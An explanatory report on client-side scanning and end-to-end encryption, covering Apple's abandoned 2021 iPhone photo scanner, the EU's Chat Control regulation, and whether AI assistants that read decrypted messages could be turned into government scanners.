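# AI assistants and client-side scanning: whether software that reads decrypted messages gives governments a way around encryption

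## End-to-end encryption, client-side scanning and AI assistants

End-to-end encryption scrambles messages so that only the devices of the people in a conversation can unscramble them. The company that carries the messages cannot read them, so it has no readable copies for hackers to steal or to hand over to the police. Signal, WhatsApp and Apple's iMessage encrypt private messages this way by default, and billions of people use them.

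Police and intelligence agencies have long complained of "going dark", or losing access to evidence because of encryption. Governments around the world have proposed laws to limit end-to-end encryption and enacted some of them, according to a law article presented in Schneier on Security's *End-to-End Encryption and “Going Dark”*.

One proposal, client-side scanning, would leave the encryption in place but check messages or photos on a person's own device, before encryption or after decryption, and act on what it finds. Cryptographers opposed it when Apple proposed a version in 2021 and when the European Union considered requiring it. Since then, phone makers, messaging services and AI companies have begun to offer AI assistants that read the same content to give users summaries or replies they want. Scanners and assistants serve different purposes, but both need access to readable messages.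 A government that failed to get a scanner onto people's phones might be able to use an assistant that is already there.

### The path of a message

Suppose Alice types a message to Bob on her phone, where the words are in plaintext, meaning readable form. When she presses send, her messaging app encrypts them into ciphertext, which nobody can read without the right key. The ciphertext travels through the messaging company's server to Bob's phone. Bob's phone created and stores a secret key that the company does not have. It uses the key to decrypt the message, and the words appear on his screen in plaintext again.

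Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues (2025) explain in *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* that end-to-end encryption must prevent outsiders from learning anything about a message's content as it travels between the two phones, including its first letter or whether it contains a particular word. Formally, an attacker who knows the message's length cannot guess any function of its content noticeably better than by chance. The attacker may be the messaging company itself. *The Messaging Layer Security (MLS) Architecture* (Beurdouche, Rescorla and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol for encrypted group chats under which even someone in full control of the delivery server should not be able to read messages. The guarantee does not cover metadata, such as who writes to whom and when, and services generally do not encrypt it.

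All of this works only if, at both ends, the app's code is correct, the phone is free of malware, and the user keeps the key secret. Users have little choice but to trust the messaging company for the code and the manufacturer for the phone. Those companies could also install a scanner or an assistant.

End-to-end encryption protects a message only until the recipient's phone decrypts it. The cryptographer Matthew Green (2025) points out in *Let's talk about AI and end-to-end encryption* that the recipient can then take a screenshot, back up their chats in plaintext or hand over the phone in a lawsuit. Messaging apps also tend to keep readable copies on the device, and Beurdouche and colleagues warn that an attacker who reaches those copies does not have to break the encryption.

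Knodel and colleagues compare an encrypted message to a letter in code, which the friend who decodes it can show to others however carefully the sender encoded it. They acknowledge that the comparison is limited, because the friend has to decide to show the letter, whereas a company can set up a phone to send out readable copies automatically, and an ordinary user would struggle to notice. They still think end-to-end encryption is worth having, partly because experts examine popular apps closely and would be much more likely to catch such copying.

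Whether scanning messages on the phone breaks end-to-end encryption depends on the definition. Under a narrow definition it does not, because no server in the middle decrypts anything. *Definition of End-to-end Encryption* (Knodel, 2023), a since-expired draft for the body that writes internet standards, uses a broader definition, under which any method that gives a third party access to message content, including scanning on the user's device, violates what users expect.

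### How client-side scanning works

Online services have scanned uploaded content on their own servers for years. End-to-end encryption stops them from scanning private messages this way, because the server holds only ciphertext. Client-side scanning moves the check to the user's phone or computer (the "client"), where the plaintext is.

In *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), the best-known critique of client-side scanning, fourteen cryptographers and security researchers describe the usual design. The company chooses a method of matching content and gives it to an organisation that keeps a collection of the targeted material. For child sexual abuse material (CSAM), that could be the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the United States or the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain. The organisation returns a list of digital fingerprints,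 which the company installs on users' devices through ordinary software updates. Each device then checks its user's content against the list. A suspected match will probably go to a server for a second automated check, and perhaps to a human reviewer, before anyone informs the police.

The fingerprints are hashes, short strings of digits that a program computes from a file. An ordinary cryptographic hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so anyone could avoid a match with the list by saving a picture in a slightly different form. Scanners therefore use a perceptual hash, which stays the same or similar after resizing or small edits.

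*Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), from Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, gives a simplified example of how a program hashes a photo. The program turns the photo grey, shrinks it, divides it into a five-by-five grid and averages the shade within each square. It then writes a 1 or a 0 for each square, depending on whether the square is brighter or darker than the average of them all. The resulting 25-digit hash is 01000 01010 01010 01111 11011. The hash of a compressed copy might differ by one or two digits, while that of an unrelated photo would usually differ by many more.

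The scanner needs a rule for how close is close enough. Let H(s) be the hash of a photo s, D the list of target hashes, and d the distance between two hashes, for example the number of digits in which they differ. The scanner flags the photo if D contains some hash h for which

d(H(s), h) ≤ ε

where ε is a threshold that the operator chooses. A higher threshold catches more altered copies and also more innocent pictures. A lower one misses more of both.

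Hash functions in real use record finer detail than a grid of 25 squares, but they still make this kind of mistake. *MONET* (2026), a paper on building a large image dataset, shows groups of unrelated pictures whose 64-bit hashes differed by only one bit. One group consisted of a bee, a bird, a motocross rider and a coffee mug, each small and on a plain background. The hashes reflected the pictures' layout but not their content. Ofcom notes that, for the same reason, two similar photos of different hamburgers may match, while two very different photos of the same hamburger should not.

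Hash matching can also find material other than child abuse images, since whoever controls the list of hashes decides what the scanner finds. A shared hash database already exists for terrorist content, and Ofcom's *Statement* (2026) on intimate image abuse recommended hash matching on certain services to find intimate images shared without consent.

A hash list cannot find a picture that nobody has catalogued. Finding one requires a classifier, a model that estimates whether new content belongs to a category such as nudity or grooming (an adult's manipulation of a child for sexual purposes). Developers train it on examples of targeted and harmless content. A classifier can also flag an innocent family photo that doesn't resemble anything on a hash list.

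Text is harder still to scan. Abelson and colleagues report that Europol, the EU's police agency, searched text with a list of some 5,000 words, including slang for drugs and guns. If every phone were scanned with such a list, it would flag hunters, gun collectors and novelists. The same researchers wrote in 2021 that working out the topic and intent of large amounts of text was a hard problem. Green observed in 2025 that nearly everything governments wanted to detect, apart from known CSAM, would need powerful machine learning. The language models in today's assistants routinely work out the topic and intent of text.

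After a match, the scanner can block the image, or show a warning and let the user decide. Neither requires telling anyone else. The scanner can also alert a child's parent, or report the match to the company, a clearinghouse or the police.

Reporting is the hardest of these to reconcile with end-to-end encryption. An outsider who receives a report learns that a message contains a certain kind of content, and the formal guarantee rules out leaking even one such fact. If the scanner reports every match, an outsider who receives no report learns that the scanner recognised nothing in the message as a target. A warning that stays on the phone reveals nothing to outsiders. Abelson and colleagues nevertheless apply their criticism to every variant, whoever receives the notice, and argue that only a policy decision keeps an installed scanner from searching for other material. That worry is more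 pressing where a reporting channel already exists, because otherwise someone would first have to build one, and outside experts would have a chance to notice.

### AI assistants and agents

An AI assistant is a program built on a large AI model that reads a user's content and answers questions about it or summarises it on request. An AI agent can also act in other apps and accounts, for instance by sending messages or buying things. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), suggests defining agentic AI as language models that are connected to other tools and are likely to be able to plan, reason, take actions and learn, according to *ICO publishes report on agentic AI and its data privacy implications* by the law firm Slaughter and May. The ICO's *AI'll get that* (2026) gives the everyday examples of paying for goods, booking flights and helping with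 household finances.

An AI assistant needs plaintext to summarise a group chat or find the restaurant that a friend suggested, because ciphertext is meaningless to a model without the key. Fully homomorphic encryption allows computation on data while it stays encrypted, but it is far too slow for this purpose. Knodel and colleagues cite an estimate by Zama, a company that develops the technique, that running an average-sized language model this way cost about $5,000 per word as of early 2025. In practice, the phone decrypts the message as usual and gives the assistant the readable version.

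Where the message goes next depends on where the model runs. If the model runs on the phone, the plaintext stays there, and Knodel and colleagues consider this fully compatible with end-to-end encryption. Phones can run only fairly small models, although these are improving. *Coordinated Networking for On-Device Agent-Augmented Real-Time Communication* (2026) argues for running agents on users' own devices during calls and online meetings, both for privacy and to spare the provider the cost of cloud computing. More demanding requests generally go to a larger model on a company's server, so the phone has to send the plaintext there. Some companies handle such requests in trusted execution environments, which are hardware-isolated parts of a server designed to keep out even the server's operator.

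Consent is difficult in either arrangement because a conversation involves more than one person. Knodel and Fábrega (2025), in *Can Bots Read Your Encrypted Messages?*, note that pasting messages into a chatbot does not strictly violate end-to-end encryption, though it may well breach confidence. An assistant inside the app can read messages without the user pasting them, and may read every one. If one person turns it on, it also reads what the others wrote, possibly without their knowledge.

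### The five parts of a scanning system

A full scanning system of the kind critics fear has five parts. A product may have only some of them, so readers can compare products that look quite different by checking which parts each one has.

1. Access to plaintext. A scanner on Alice's phone can examine a photo before her messaging app encrypts it.
2. A target set by someone other than the user. For known CSAM, this is a list of hashes from an organisation such as NCMEC.
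3. A means of judging content. PhotoDNA, a perceptual hash function from Microsoft, is one that many people in the field know.
4. A channel that reports or blocks. US law requires providers to report content flagged as CSAM to NCMEC's clearinghouse, and Abelson and colleagues put Facebook's US reports for 2020 alone at more than 20 million suspected cases.
5. A legal or technical bar to refusing. The EU proposal included detection orders, which would oblige a service to search for child sexual abuse content whether or not the service or its users agreed.

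Antivirus software reads the files on a computer, compares them with a list that the vendor maintains, and blocks what it recognises. Few people object, because the owner chose the program and can remove it. Abelson and colleagues distinguish antivirus programs and ad blockers, which protect the user, from client-side scanning, which works against the user's interests.

An AI assistant in ordinary use can read plaintext and judge far more kinds of content than a list of hashes can match. Unlike with client-side scanning, the user chooses what the assistant looks for by asking a question, receives the answer, and can usually switch the assistant off. But it may not take much to remove some of these differences. An assistant that runs on a server already sends plaintext off the phone, and an agent that can send email for its owner is technically able to send a report to someone else.

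Green thinks that once an assistant can read and judge plaintext, a government has very little left to demand, and the only remaining question is who is allowed to talk to the assistant. The risk may be smaller than that, because a company can build a useful assistant without the three things that would turn it against its user: a target set from outside, a duty to report and no way to refuse.

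## Apple's 2021 plan to scan photos on the iPhone

In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would check photos for known child sexual abuse material before uploading them to iCloud Photos, its online photo storage. Police and intelligence agencies had lobbied for client-side scanning since 2018, but according to Abelson and colleagues Apple was the first to propose a concrete design. The system could have reached more than a billion devices.

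At the same time, Apple announced a separate feature that would warn children about sexually explicit images in its Messages app. Many people confused it with the photo scanner, which did not examine messages. Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, admitted a week later that the company had handled the announcement poorly, according to MacRumors' *Craig Federighi Acknowledges Confusion Around Apple Child Safety Features* (2021).

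### From a photo to a report

Apple could not compile the list of target images itself, because NCMEC is the only non-governmental organisation that US law allows to hold child abuse images. NCMEC and similar organisations in other countries would supply hashes of images they had verified. In its *Security Threat Model Review*, Apple (2021) promised to use a hash only if at least two organisations under different governments had submitted it independently.

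Apple's perceptual hash, NeuralHash, starts with a neural network that turns a photo into a series of numbers, which are similar for photos that look alike. The program then reduces each number to a single bit (The Eclectic Light Company, *How Apple intends checking images for CSAM*, 2021). PhotoDNA accepts hashes that are close, but NeuralHash requires them to be identical, so its threshold ε in the matching rule given earlier is zero.

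The next problem was where to compare the hashes. If Apple had put a readable list on every phone, offenders could have tested which of their images were on it, and Apple would have learned about everybody's photos if phones had sent it their hashes. Apple instead used private set intersection, which finds the items that two lists have in common without revealing the rest. *The Apple PSI System* (Bhowmick, Boneh and colleagues, 2021) sets out the protocol, which in simplified form works as follows.

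A program converts each hash into a point on an elliptic curve. Computers can easily add such points or multiply them by whole numbers, but cannot feasibly work out which number someone multiplied by. Apple chooses a secret number α, multiplies every point on the list by it and stores the results in a table. It fills the empty places with random values. Educated Guesswork, a blog by the security engineer Eric Rescorla, points out that gaps would show which hashes could not produce a match. Every iPhone receives the same table as part of its operating system. It also receives L = αG, where G is a fixed public point.

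When the user uploads a photo, the phone converts its hash into a point F and looks up the corresponding entry, P, in the table. If the photo is on the list, P = αF. The phone then picks two random numbers, β and γ, and computes

Q = βF + γG

S = βP + γL

The phone locks a small data package, which Apple called a safety voucher, with a key made from S. It sends the voucher and Q to Apple along with the photo. Apple multiplies Q by its secret number and gets αβF + αγG. If P = αF, this equals S, so Apple can make the key and unlock the voucher. If the photo is not on the list, the result differs from S and Apple cannot unlock the voucher. The phone performs the same steps in both cases, so the user cannot tell whether a photo matched.

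After Apple removes the first layer of encryption from a matching voucher, a second layer still protects the photo's NeuralHash and a low-resolution copy. The phone generates one key to this second layer for the whole account, and each matching voucher gives Apple only one share of that key. Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) gives the example of a secret split into a thousand shares with a threshold of ten, where any ten shares rebuild the secret but nine reveal nothing about it. The principle is similar to needing at least two points to determine a line on a graph. In *A Review of the Cryptography Behind the Apple PSI System* (2021), which Apple published, the cryptographer Benny Pinkas confirmed the security proofs and noted that the secret sharing would withstand even an attacker with unlimited computing power.

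The phone also mixes in decoy vouchers so that Apple cannot count an account's real matches while they remain below the threshold. Apple stated that its servers would learn nothing about a user's photos until the threshold was reached, which was a slight exaggeration. Under the protocol that Bhowmick and colleagues specify, the server cannot see any picture before then, but it can identify a group of vouchers that are either real matches or decoys, and so can rule out all the other photos as matches.

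Once an account passes the threshold, Apple can open only its matching vouchers. Apple checks the low-resolution copies with a second perceptual hash, which it keeps secret on its servers. An Apple employee then looks at them. If they show child abuse, the employee disables the account and reports the user to NCMEC, which works with the police. The user can appeal.

Apple's plan had every part of a scanning system except a way to stop users from opting out. The phone would have hashed photos only if its owner used iCloud Photos, which anyone could turn off.

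### The threshold of 30

In a document dated 13 August 2021, Apple explained why it expected to set the threshold at 30 matching images, according to MacRumors' *Apple Outlines Security and Privacy of CSAM Detection System in New Document* (2021). It wanted the chance of wrongly flagging any given account to stay below one in a trillion, and it cautiously assumed that NeuralHash would wrongly match one innocent photo in a million.

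Take a user with 100,000 innocent photos. The expected number of false matches is

100,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 0.1

Most such users would have none. If each false match is an independent accident, the chance of 30 or more is about

0.1³⁰ / 30! ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁶³

where 30! means 30 × 29 × 28 and so on down to 1. One in a trillion is 10⁻¹², so the result is far smaller than it needed to be. A threshold of eight would have been enough for this user. Apple chose 30 because it also assumed that every photo library was larger than the largest one in existence, as Educated Guesswork's *More on Apple's Client-side CSAM Scanning* explains. At the assumed error rate, a library would need nearly six million photos before the chance of 30 false matches reached one in a trillion.

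Apple compared 100 million innocent photos with NCMEC's list and found three false matches, a lower error rate than it had assumed. Apple described its assumption as two orders of magnitude (100 times) stricter than this result, but it was only about 33 times stricter. Three errors are too few to determine the rate precisely. A true rate of nine in 100 million would also be consistent with the test, and would still be well below the rate Apple assumed.

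A second test, on about 500,000 pornographic images, produced no false matches, but a sample of that size could easily produce none even if the true rate were several per million. The critique *ftpsi parameters*, by the Canadian non-profit Open Privacy, objects that Apple disclosed almost nothing about its test photos and that NeuralHash may not treat all kinds of image alike. Even so, at six errors per million, 30 independent false matches in a library of 100,000 photos would be practically impossible.

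The calculation depends much more on the false matches being independent, and even accidental ones might not be. NeuralHash is supposed to give similar photos the same hash, so if one photo in a rapid burst matched the list, the others might match too. Deliberate collisions are a bigger problem. A collision occurs when two different images have the same hash, and people can create one by altering a harmless picture. Someone who can make one such picture can make 30 and send them all to the same person, in which case the rate of accidental errors is irrelevant.

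Outsiders soon showed that this was feasible. An early version of NeuralHash was already present in iOS 14, the iPhone's operating system at the time, and they reconstructed it in barely two weeks. Abelson and colleagues report that within 48 hours of the code's publication, anonymous parties had made several collisions and released a tool for making more.

Apple had anticipated such attacks and meant its second hash and human reviewers to catch them. An attacker would have to defeat both to get an innocent person reported. More likely, an employee would look at someone's harmless pictures, or protesters or offenders would send in so many that the reviewers could not keep up. Human review offers less protection to someone whose enemy has planted real abuse images in their library. Abelson and colleagues note that people already send such images to journalists and then report the journalists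 to the authorities.

Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson were technical directors at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and its parent, the intelligence agency GCHQ. Levy and Robinson (2022), in *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms*, treat collisions as ordinary false matches, which existing reporting systems are designed to check for. They know of no real attack on perceptual hashes in more than a decade of widespread use. For most of that time, however, companies ran the hashing on their own servers, where outsiders could not easily study it.

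### "Bugs in our Pockets" and the replies to it

Two months after Apple's announcement, Abelson and colleagues published their critique of client-side scanning. They acknowledged that Apple had used some of the best people in the field, but they could find no design, Apple's or any other, that would substantially help the police without undue risk to everyone else. Levy and Robinson, who stressed that they were not setting out government policy, thought many of the risks were manageable.

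One risk was that the list of targets would grow. Abelson and colleagues suggested that courts might require phones to block intimate images shared without consent, and that copyright owners might then ask for pirated material to be blocked too. NCMEC also looks for missing children, so there could be pressure to add face recognition. Users would struggle to notice these additions, since nobody can publish illegal images for them to inspect.

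Apple first replied that two organisations under different governments had to submit each hash. It also planned to publish a root hash, a short fingerprint of the whole list, which users could compare with the one on their own phones. Outside auditors could confirm that Apple had added nothing to the list. If the hash of a political photo got onto the list anyway, the reviewers would see that the photo did not show abuse and would not report anyone.

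These measures would have made it difficult for Apple to make secret changes. They would have protected less well against mistakes or deception by the organisations supplying the hashes, because Apple's auditors would not have seen the original images. Levy and Robinson proposed a single worldwide list and an audit of its actual contents. Such an audit is currently illegal, though they thought the law would be fairly easy to change. Abelson and colleagues describe a trick that the audit might still miss, in which someone alters a real abuse image so that its hash also matches an unrelated picture, such as a photo of the Tiananmen protests. An auditor would see only the abuse image, so the human reviewers would be the main remaining protection.

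A government might instead pressure Apple openly. Abelson and colleagues wrote that Britain, Australia and the EU already had laws that let them make companies redirect their scanning to new targets. Two friendly governments could also work together to get around Apple's rule, and Abelson and colleagues asked what Apple would do if Russia and Belarus submitted a list. A government might also demand a threshold lower than 30.

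Apple promised in its *Expanded Protections for Children Frequently Asked Questions* (2021) to refuse any request to expand the system, and said it had refused demands to weaken users' privacy before. Its critics pointed to cases where it had complied with such demands. Apple had moved its Chinese users' iCloud data to data centres controlled by a state-owned company, and had removed a voting app linked to the opposition leader Alexei Navalny from its Russian app store.

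Levy and Robinson knew of no law that would let an oppressive government compel NCMEC or the Internet Watch Foundation to add an image, though they accepted that it might try other means. This offers some reassurance about the organisations that keep the lists, but not about Apple, which has customers and staff in many countries. Apple's promise would also offer little protection against a law requiring companies to scan, such as the one the European Commission proposed in 2022.

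Abelson and colleagues also thought that a scanner would give attackers new ways into the phone. Their main example was Green Dam, a program that China required on all new PCs from 2009. The authorities presented it as a pornography filter, but it also searched for terms such as "Falun Gong", the name of a banned spiritual movement, and reported them. Flaws in its code allowed any website a user visited to take over the computer.

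Apple's scanner would have had much more limited access to the phone, and Abelson and colleagues considered a failure like Green Dam's much less likely. They still worried about how many people everyone would have to trust, including staff at Apple and at the organisations supplying the hashes, any of whom might be corrupt or give in to threats. Levy and Robinson replied that a company's own developers would write and update a scanner like any other part of its software, and that antivirus programs often have deeper access to a device. Their reply is a good answer to the worry about bugs but a weaker one to the worry about insiders. Levy and Robinson themselves advise assuming that at least one person who manages an abuse database has a sexual interest in children.

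These risks would not be worth taking if offenders could easily avoid the scanner, and they could do so by turning off iCloud Photos or altering their images. Abelson and colleagues cite a study by Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye in which almost invisible changes let 99.9% of images escape detection by perceptual hashes. Loosening the match to catch the altered copies would have flagged too many innocent pictures for people to review. Apple's plan also covered only photos, although most child abuse material had been video for some years.

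Levy and Robinson accepted that committed offenders would get past any scanner, but argued that scanning could still catch others. They cited British results from detection by technology companies, most of it on servers. In 2021 the National Crime Agency received 102,842 reports from the industry and passed 20,038 on to police forces and its own teams. The reports led to more than 6,500 arrests or voluntary interviews, and the authorities protected over 8,700 children. Levy and Robinson could not say how many convictions the reports had led to.

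They also pointed out that evasion matters less when a scanner is meant to protect the phone's owner, since a child whom an adult is grooming has little reason to tamper with it. They suggested, among other things, a language model on the phone that would recognise grooming, warn the child and encourage them to report the conversation. This is a reasonable case for some client-side scanning, but not for Apple's photo scanner, which looked for offenders' collections and gave the phone's owner no warning.

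Apple would be searching people it had no reason to suspect, an objection that no engineering could fully answer. Abelson and colleagues compared client-side scanning to wiretapping everyone. An ordinary wiretap in the United States needs a court order, and in 2020 it cost $119,000 on average. They regarded the trouble and expense as a protection, because police cannot afford to listen to everybody, but a scanner on every phone would make searching cheap.

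Apple answered that its system would be much more private than those of other companies, which already scanned all the photos on their servers. This was largely true for innocent users, almost none of whom would ever have had a photo seen by an Apple employee. But a server scan covers only photos that users have uploaded, whereas Abelson and colleagues thought that only a small change would make the phone's scanner examine photos the owner had never meant to upload.

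Levy and Robinson replied that fraud detection and antivirus software already examine private data on people's devices, and sometimes incriminate the owner. They also cited a survey of 9,410 adults in eight European countries, over 75% of whom considered detecting child sexual abuse on a platform at least as important as personal privacy. Respondents widely supported detection, but not necessarily on people's own phones. Levy and Robinson acknowledged that these social questions had no simple technical answer and needed democratic debate. They concluded only that the risks did not make client-side scanning "axiomatically unwise" in an appropriate setting.

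That conclusion is compatible with much of what Abelson and colleagues wrote about Apple's design. The two sides differ mainly in how much they trust institutions. Levy and Robinson expected audits, reviewers and the law to limit a scanner to its intended purpose, while Abelson and colleagues expected governments to gradually weaken those limits. Apple could use cryptography to hide innocent photos from itself, but not to determine which expectation was right.

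### Why Apple dropped the plan

Apple postponed the launch in early September 2021, about a month after the announcement, saying it would take more time to gather advice and make improvements. Abelson and colleagues praised the company for publishing the design in advance and for the delay.

In December 2022 Apple said it had abandoned the scanner. On the same day it announced optional end-to-end encryption for iCloud Photos, which had previously lacked it.

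Apple explained its decision more fully in August 2023, after a child safety group called the Heat Initiative asked it to detect abuse images in iCloud. Erik Neuenschwander, Apple's director of user privacy and child safety, replied that scanning everyone's private iCloud data would create new openings for data thieves. He added that searching for one kind of content could lead to mass surveillance and to demands to search encrypted messages. Apple had dismissed similar objections two years earlier. The company had changed its mind about whether it could contain the risks, although nobody had found a flaw in the cryptography.

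### Communication Safety

Apple kept the other feature, Communication Safety, which works on children's accounts in a family group. A classifier on the phone examines images the child sends or receives in Messages and estimates whether they are sexually explicit. If it flags an image, the phone blurs it, warns the child, offers help and asks whether they want to continue.

Unlike the photo scanner, Communication Safety can recognise new pictures. But a parent decides whether to turn it on, and Apple learns nothing about the images, the warnings or what the child does next. If the classifier is wrong, the child sees an unnecessary warning and can look at the picture anyway. Nobody gets reported to NCMEC or the police. Britain's later plan to block nude images on children's phones would use the same kind of detection but remove the option to view the picture anyway.

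Apple's original version of Communication Safety could send an alert from a child's phone to a parent. If a child under 13 chose to view or send an explicit image after two warnings, and a parent had signed up for alerts, the parent would receive a message without the image. New America's *A Technical Explainer on Apple's Concerning Privacy Changes* warned that the feature would probably affect LGBTQ+ children most, because an alert might reveal their sexuality to their parents and even lead to abuse. Apple replied to such concerns that the child would always know about the alert beforehand and could avoid it by not continuing. That would have been little help to a child who was curious or under pressure. Apple left out the parental alerts when it released Communication Safety in December 2021.

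## The EU's child sexual abuse regulation, known as Chat Control

Apple could drop its photo scanner because no law required it to scan. In May 2022, while Apple's plan was on hold, the European Commission proposed a law that could have forced online services to search their users' messages and photos for child sexual abuse. The Commission drafts EU laws, but the elected European Parliament and the Council, which represents member states' governments, must agree to them. The three institutions were still negotiating this one in early December 2026. Its official name is the Regulation to Prevent and Combat Child Sexual Abuse, but most people know it as Chat Control.

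### The Commission's 2022 proposal

The proposal would have required hosting and messaging services to assess and reduce the risk that offenders would use them. If a significant risk remained, a national authority could have asked a court or an independent administrative authority to issue a detection order. The order would have required the service to search for child sexual abuse content for up to two years, or for grooming for up to one year.

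Orders could have covered known images, new images and grooming. A list of hashes is enough to find known images, but services would have needed classifiers to find new images and grooming. A grooming order would have applied only to conversations that included a child.

A new agency, the EU Centre, would have supplied the hashes and other indicators, checked the services' reports and passed credible ones to the police. According to Meister (2026), in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase*, the Commission wanted services to search all their users' content, not only that of suspects.

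The Commission did not prescribe a technology, and it did not exempt services with end-to-end encryption. To obey an order, such a service would have had to abandon encryption or check messages on users' devices. A day after the proposal, a group of organisations, companies and security experts warned in Article 19's *Joint statement on the dangers of the EU's proposed regulation* (2022) that member states could compel even encrypted services to scan.

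A detection order would have barred both the service and its users from refusing scanning, which Apple's plan did not do.

### The scientists' letters and the problem of false alarms

Hundreds of scientists have signed open letters against the proposal. Ylva Johansson, then the EU commissioner responsible for it, answered one letter in 2023 by pointing out that the proposal did not require any particular technology. The scientists replied in Euronews (2023) that services would still need a technology that worked, and that nothing available could reliably detect new abuse images or grooming. They doubted that anything would be able to for decades. That forecast now looks too confident, because language models have become much better at following conversations.

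Another letter, in 2024, opposed a draft that required client-side scanning on encrypted messaging apps, according to CEPIS's *Open Letter Calls on Academics to Oppose EU’s Proposed Child Sexual Abuse*. In July 2025 the governments considered a narrower draft, which covered images and web addresses but no longer text or audio. About 500 researchers from 34 countries opposed that one too, according to Help Net Security's *Nearly 500 researchers urge EU to rethink controversial CSAM scanning proposal*. They argued that detection on the device undermines end-to-end encryption however a company builds it. They also warned that detectors would make too many mistakes for use on hundreds of millions of people, as quoted in *‘Danger to Democracy’* by Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament for the Pirate Party and a leading opponent of the regulation.

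Even a good detector makes many mistakes when the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose that one image in a million on a large service is illegal, and that a detector catches 90% of the illegal images and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. Among a billion images, 1,000 are illegal, and the detector flags 900 of them. It also flags 999,999 of the 999,999,000 harmless images. The share of its flags that are right is

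900 / (900 + 999,999) ≈ 0.0009, or 0.09%

The detector flags more than 1,100 harmless images for every illegal one it finds. Even if it caught all 1,000 illegal images, only 0.1% of its flags would be correct.

The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on the share of images that are illegal, which nobody knows exactly. If one image in 10,000 were illegal, about 8% of the same detector's flags would be correct.

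A company could have its staff check the flags before telling the police. At ten seconds each, a million flags would take about 350 people a full working day, which a large company could afford. But the staff would be looking at strangers' private pictures, many of them probably family photos or nude photos of adults, since a classifier is more likely to wrongly flag those than a landscape.

Matching known images causes far fewer false alarms than detecting new ones. Suppose that one image in a million is a copy of a listed image and a scanner catches 90% of these copies. About 47% of its flags would be right at the error rate Apple assumed for NeuralHash (one in a million), and about 97% at the rate Apple measured (three in 100 million). Apple also planned to wait for 30 matches before looking at anyone's photos. Someone has already confirmed that a listed image shows abuse, whereas a reviewer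 has to judge a new image without that confirmation.

The 2025 letter still rejected detection of both known and new material. Muffett's *it is simply not feasible to perform detection* highlights the letter's claim that no filter could search for both among hundreds of millions of users with acceptable accuracy. The arithmetic supports this claim much better for new images than for known ones. For known images, the scientists' better argument is that offenders can avoid a match by altering the files slightly.

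The share of correct flags also depends on whom a service searches. If it searched only people whom police had good reason to suspect, and one in a hundred of those people's images was illegal, about 90% of the flags from the detector in the example would be correct.

### Voluntary scanning or compulsory orders

Parliament settled on targeted searches in 2023. It kept compulsory detection orders for users under suspicion, but only a court could issue them, as a last resort and for a limited time. It also rejected scanning end-to-end encrypted messages.

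The governments took until 26 November 2025 to agree on a position. Denmark, which then held the Council's rotating presidency, had proposed a new text after objections from civil society and technology companies, according to *Protecting Children Online* (2025), a statement by the technology trade association CCIA. The Council dropped compulsory scanning. It wanted to make permanent a temporary exception to EU privacy rules that let companies scan voluntarily, according to a summary by CDE Almería, a Spanish documentation centre. Magnus Brunner, the commissioner for home affairs, told members of Parliament that he was disappointed by this weaker version and preferred Parliament's, Solenn Paulic reported for Agence Europe.

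Parliament wants to force companies to search a few people, while the Council, which represents the member states' governments, wants to let companies search everybody. Under the Council's version, the company chooses whether to scan, but its users can avoid scanning only by leaving the service or, if encrypted messages remain excluded, by using encrypted chats.

Critics also doubt that companies would be entirely free to refuse to scan. *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (Tsai, 2025) quotes the writer Ken Macon, who argued that the Council's text would reward services that scanned and penalise those that did not. That would be weaker pressure than a detection order, which a company could not lawfully ignore.

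The governments have practical objections to Parliament's approach. Meister reports that they doubted targeted orders would be much use, because the police can already demand a suspect's data from a service and examine it themselves. An order against known suspects also cannot find an offender whom nobody suspects. The Council feared that if services searched only individual users, they might detect less abuse material than they do now.

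The Council's own lawyers, however, consider it unlawful to scan private communications without suspicion. In 2026 they objected to a compromise text on the same grounds, although they accepted voluntary scanning of public content. Markéta Gregorová, who negotiates for the Greens in Parliament, said in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026) that any text permitting mass surveillance would fail in court. Making the scanning voluntary for companies does not obviously answer that objection, since the law would still allow them to read the messages of people under no suspicion.

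### The permission lapsed for more than three months

Companies need special permission to scan voluntarily because EU law otherwise forbids them to monitor private communications. The earlier temporary permission was due to expire on 3 April 2026, before negotiators could finish the permanent regulation.

In March, Parliament voted on whether to extend the permission. Breyer, quoted by Tsai, says that Parliament rejected the automated assessment of unknown material by one vote. The extension failed, and the permission lapsed in April.

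Two days before the deadline, the Internet Watch Foundation and other child protection groups warned in their *Joint Statement Calling for a Durable Legal Framework to Protect Children* (2026) that services would lose the legal clarity they needed to detect and report abuse. Some large technology companies kept scanning anyway, which Meister describes as illegal.

The EU restored the permission in July. Roberta Metsola, Parliament's president, got the measure through with what Rudl calls a procedural trick. Regulation (EU) 2026/1881 allows voluntary scanning until 3 April 2028. It expressly excludes end-to-end encrypted communications, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), a digest by the anoni.net community.

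Kurier's *EU einig bei „Chatkontrolle“* (2026) lists Gmail, Outlook and Instagram among the services that can use the permission. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) lists Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo as the companies that scan voluntarily. They can scan on their own servers, where they hold readable messages, so the interim regulation does not depend on scanners on people's phones.

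### The case for a wider search

Child protection groups want the permanent regulation to cover more than known images. The IWF, which keeps one of the main hash lists, argued in November 2025 that matching known images was effective, already in use and protective of privacy. A coalition of children's rights advocates, quoted by the network Eurochild in December 2025, called for a lasting legal basis for voluntary detection of every form of child sexual abuse, including grooming. In February 2026 the IWF and 108 other organisations urged EU leaders to pass a strong law quickly (IWF, 2026).

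These groups have good reasons to want more than hash matching. A hash list cannot find pictures of a child whose abuse nobody has discovered yet, and those may be the pictures that would help the police stop it. Detecting grooming might protect a child before any pictures exist. The British arrests that Levy and Robinson cited suggest that reports from technology companies can help the police, and most of those reports came from scanning on servers.

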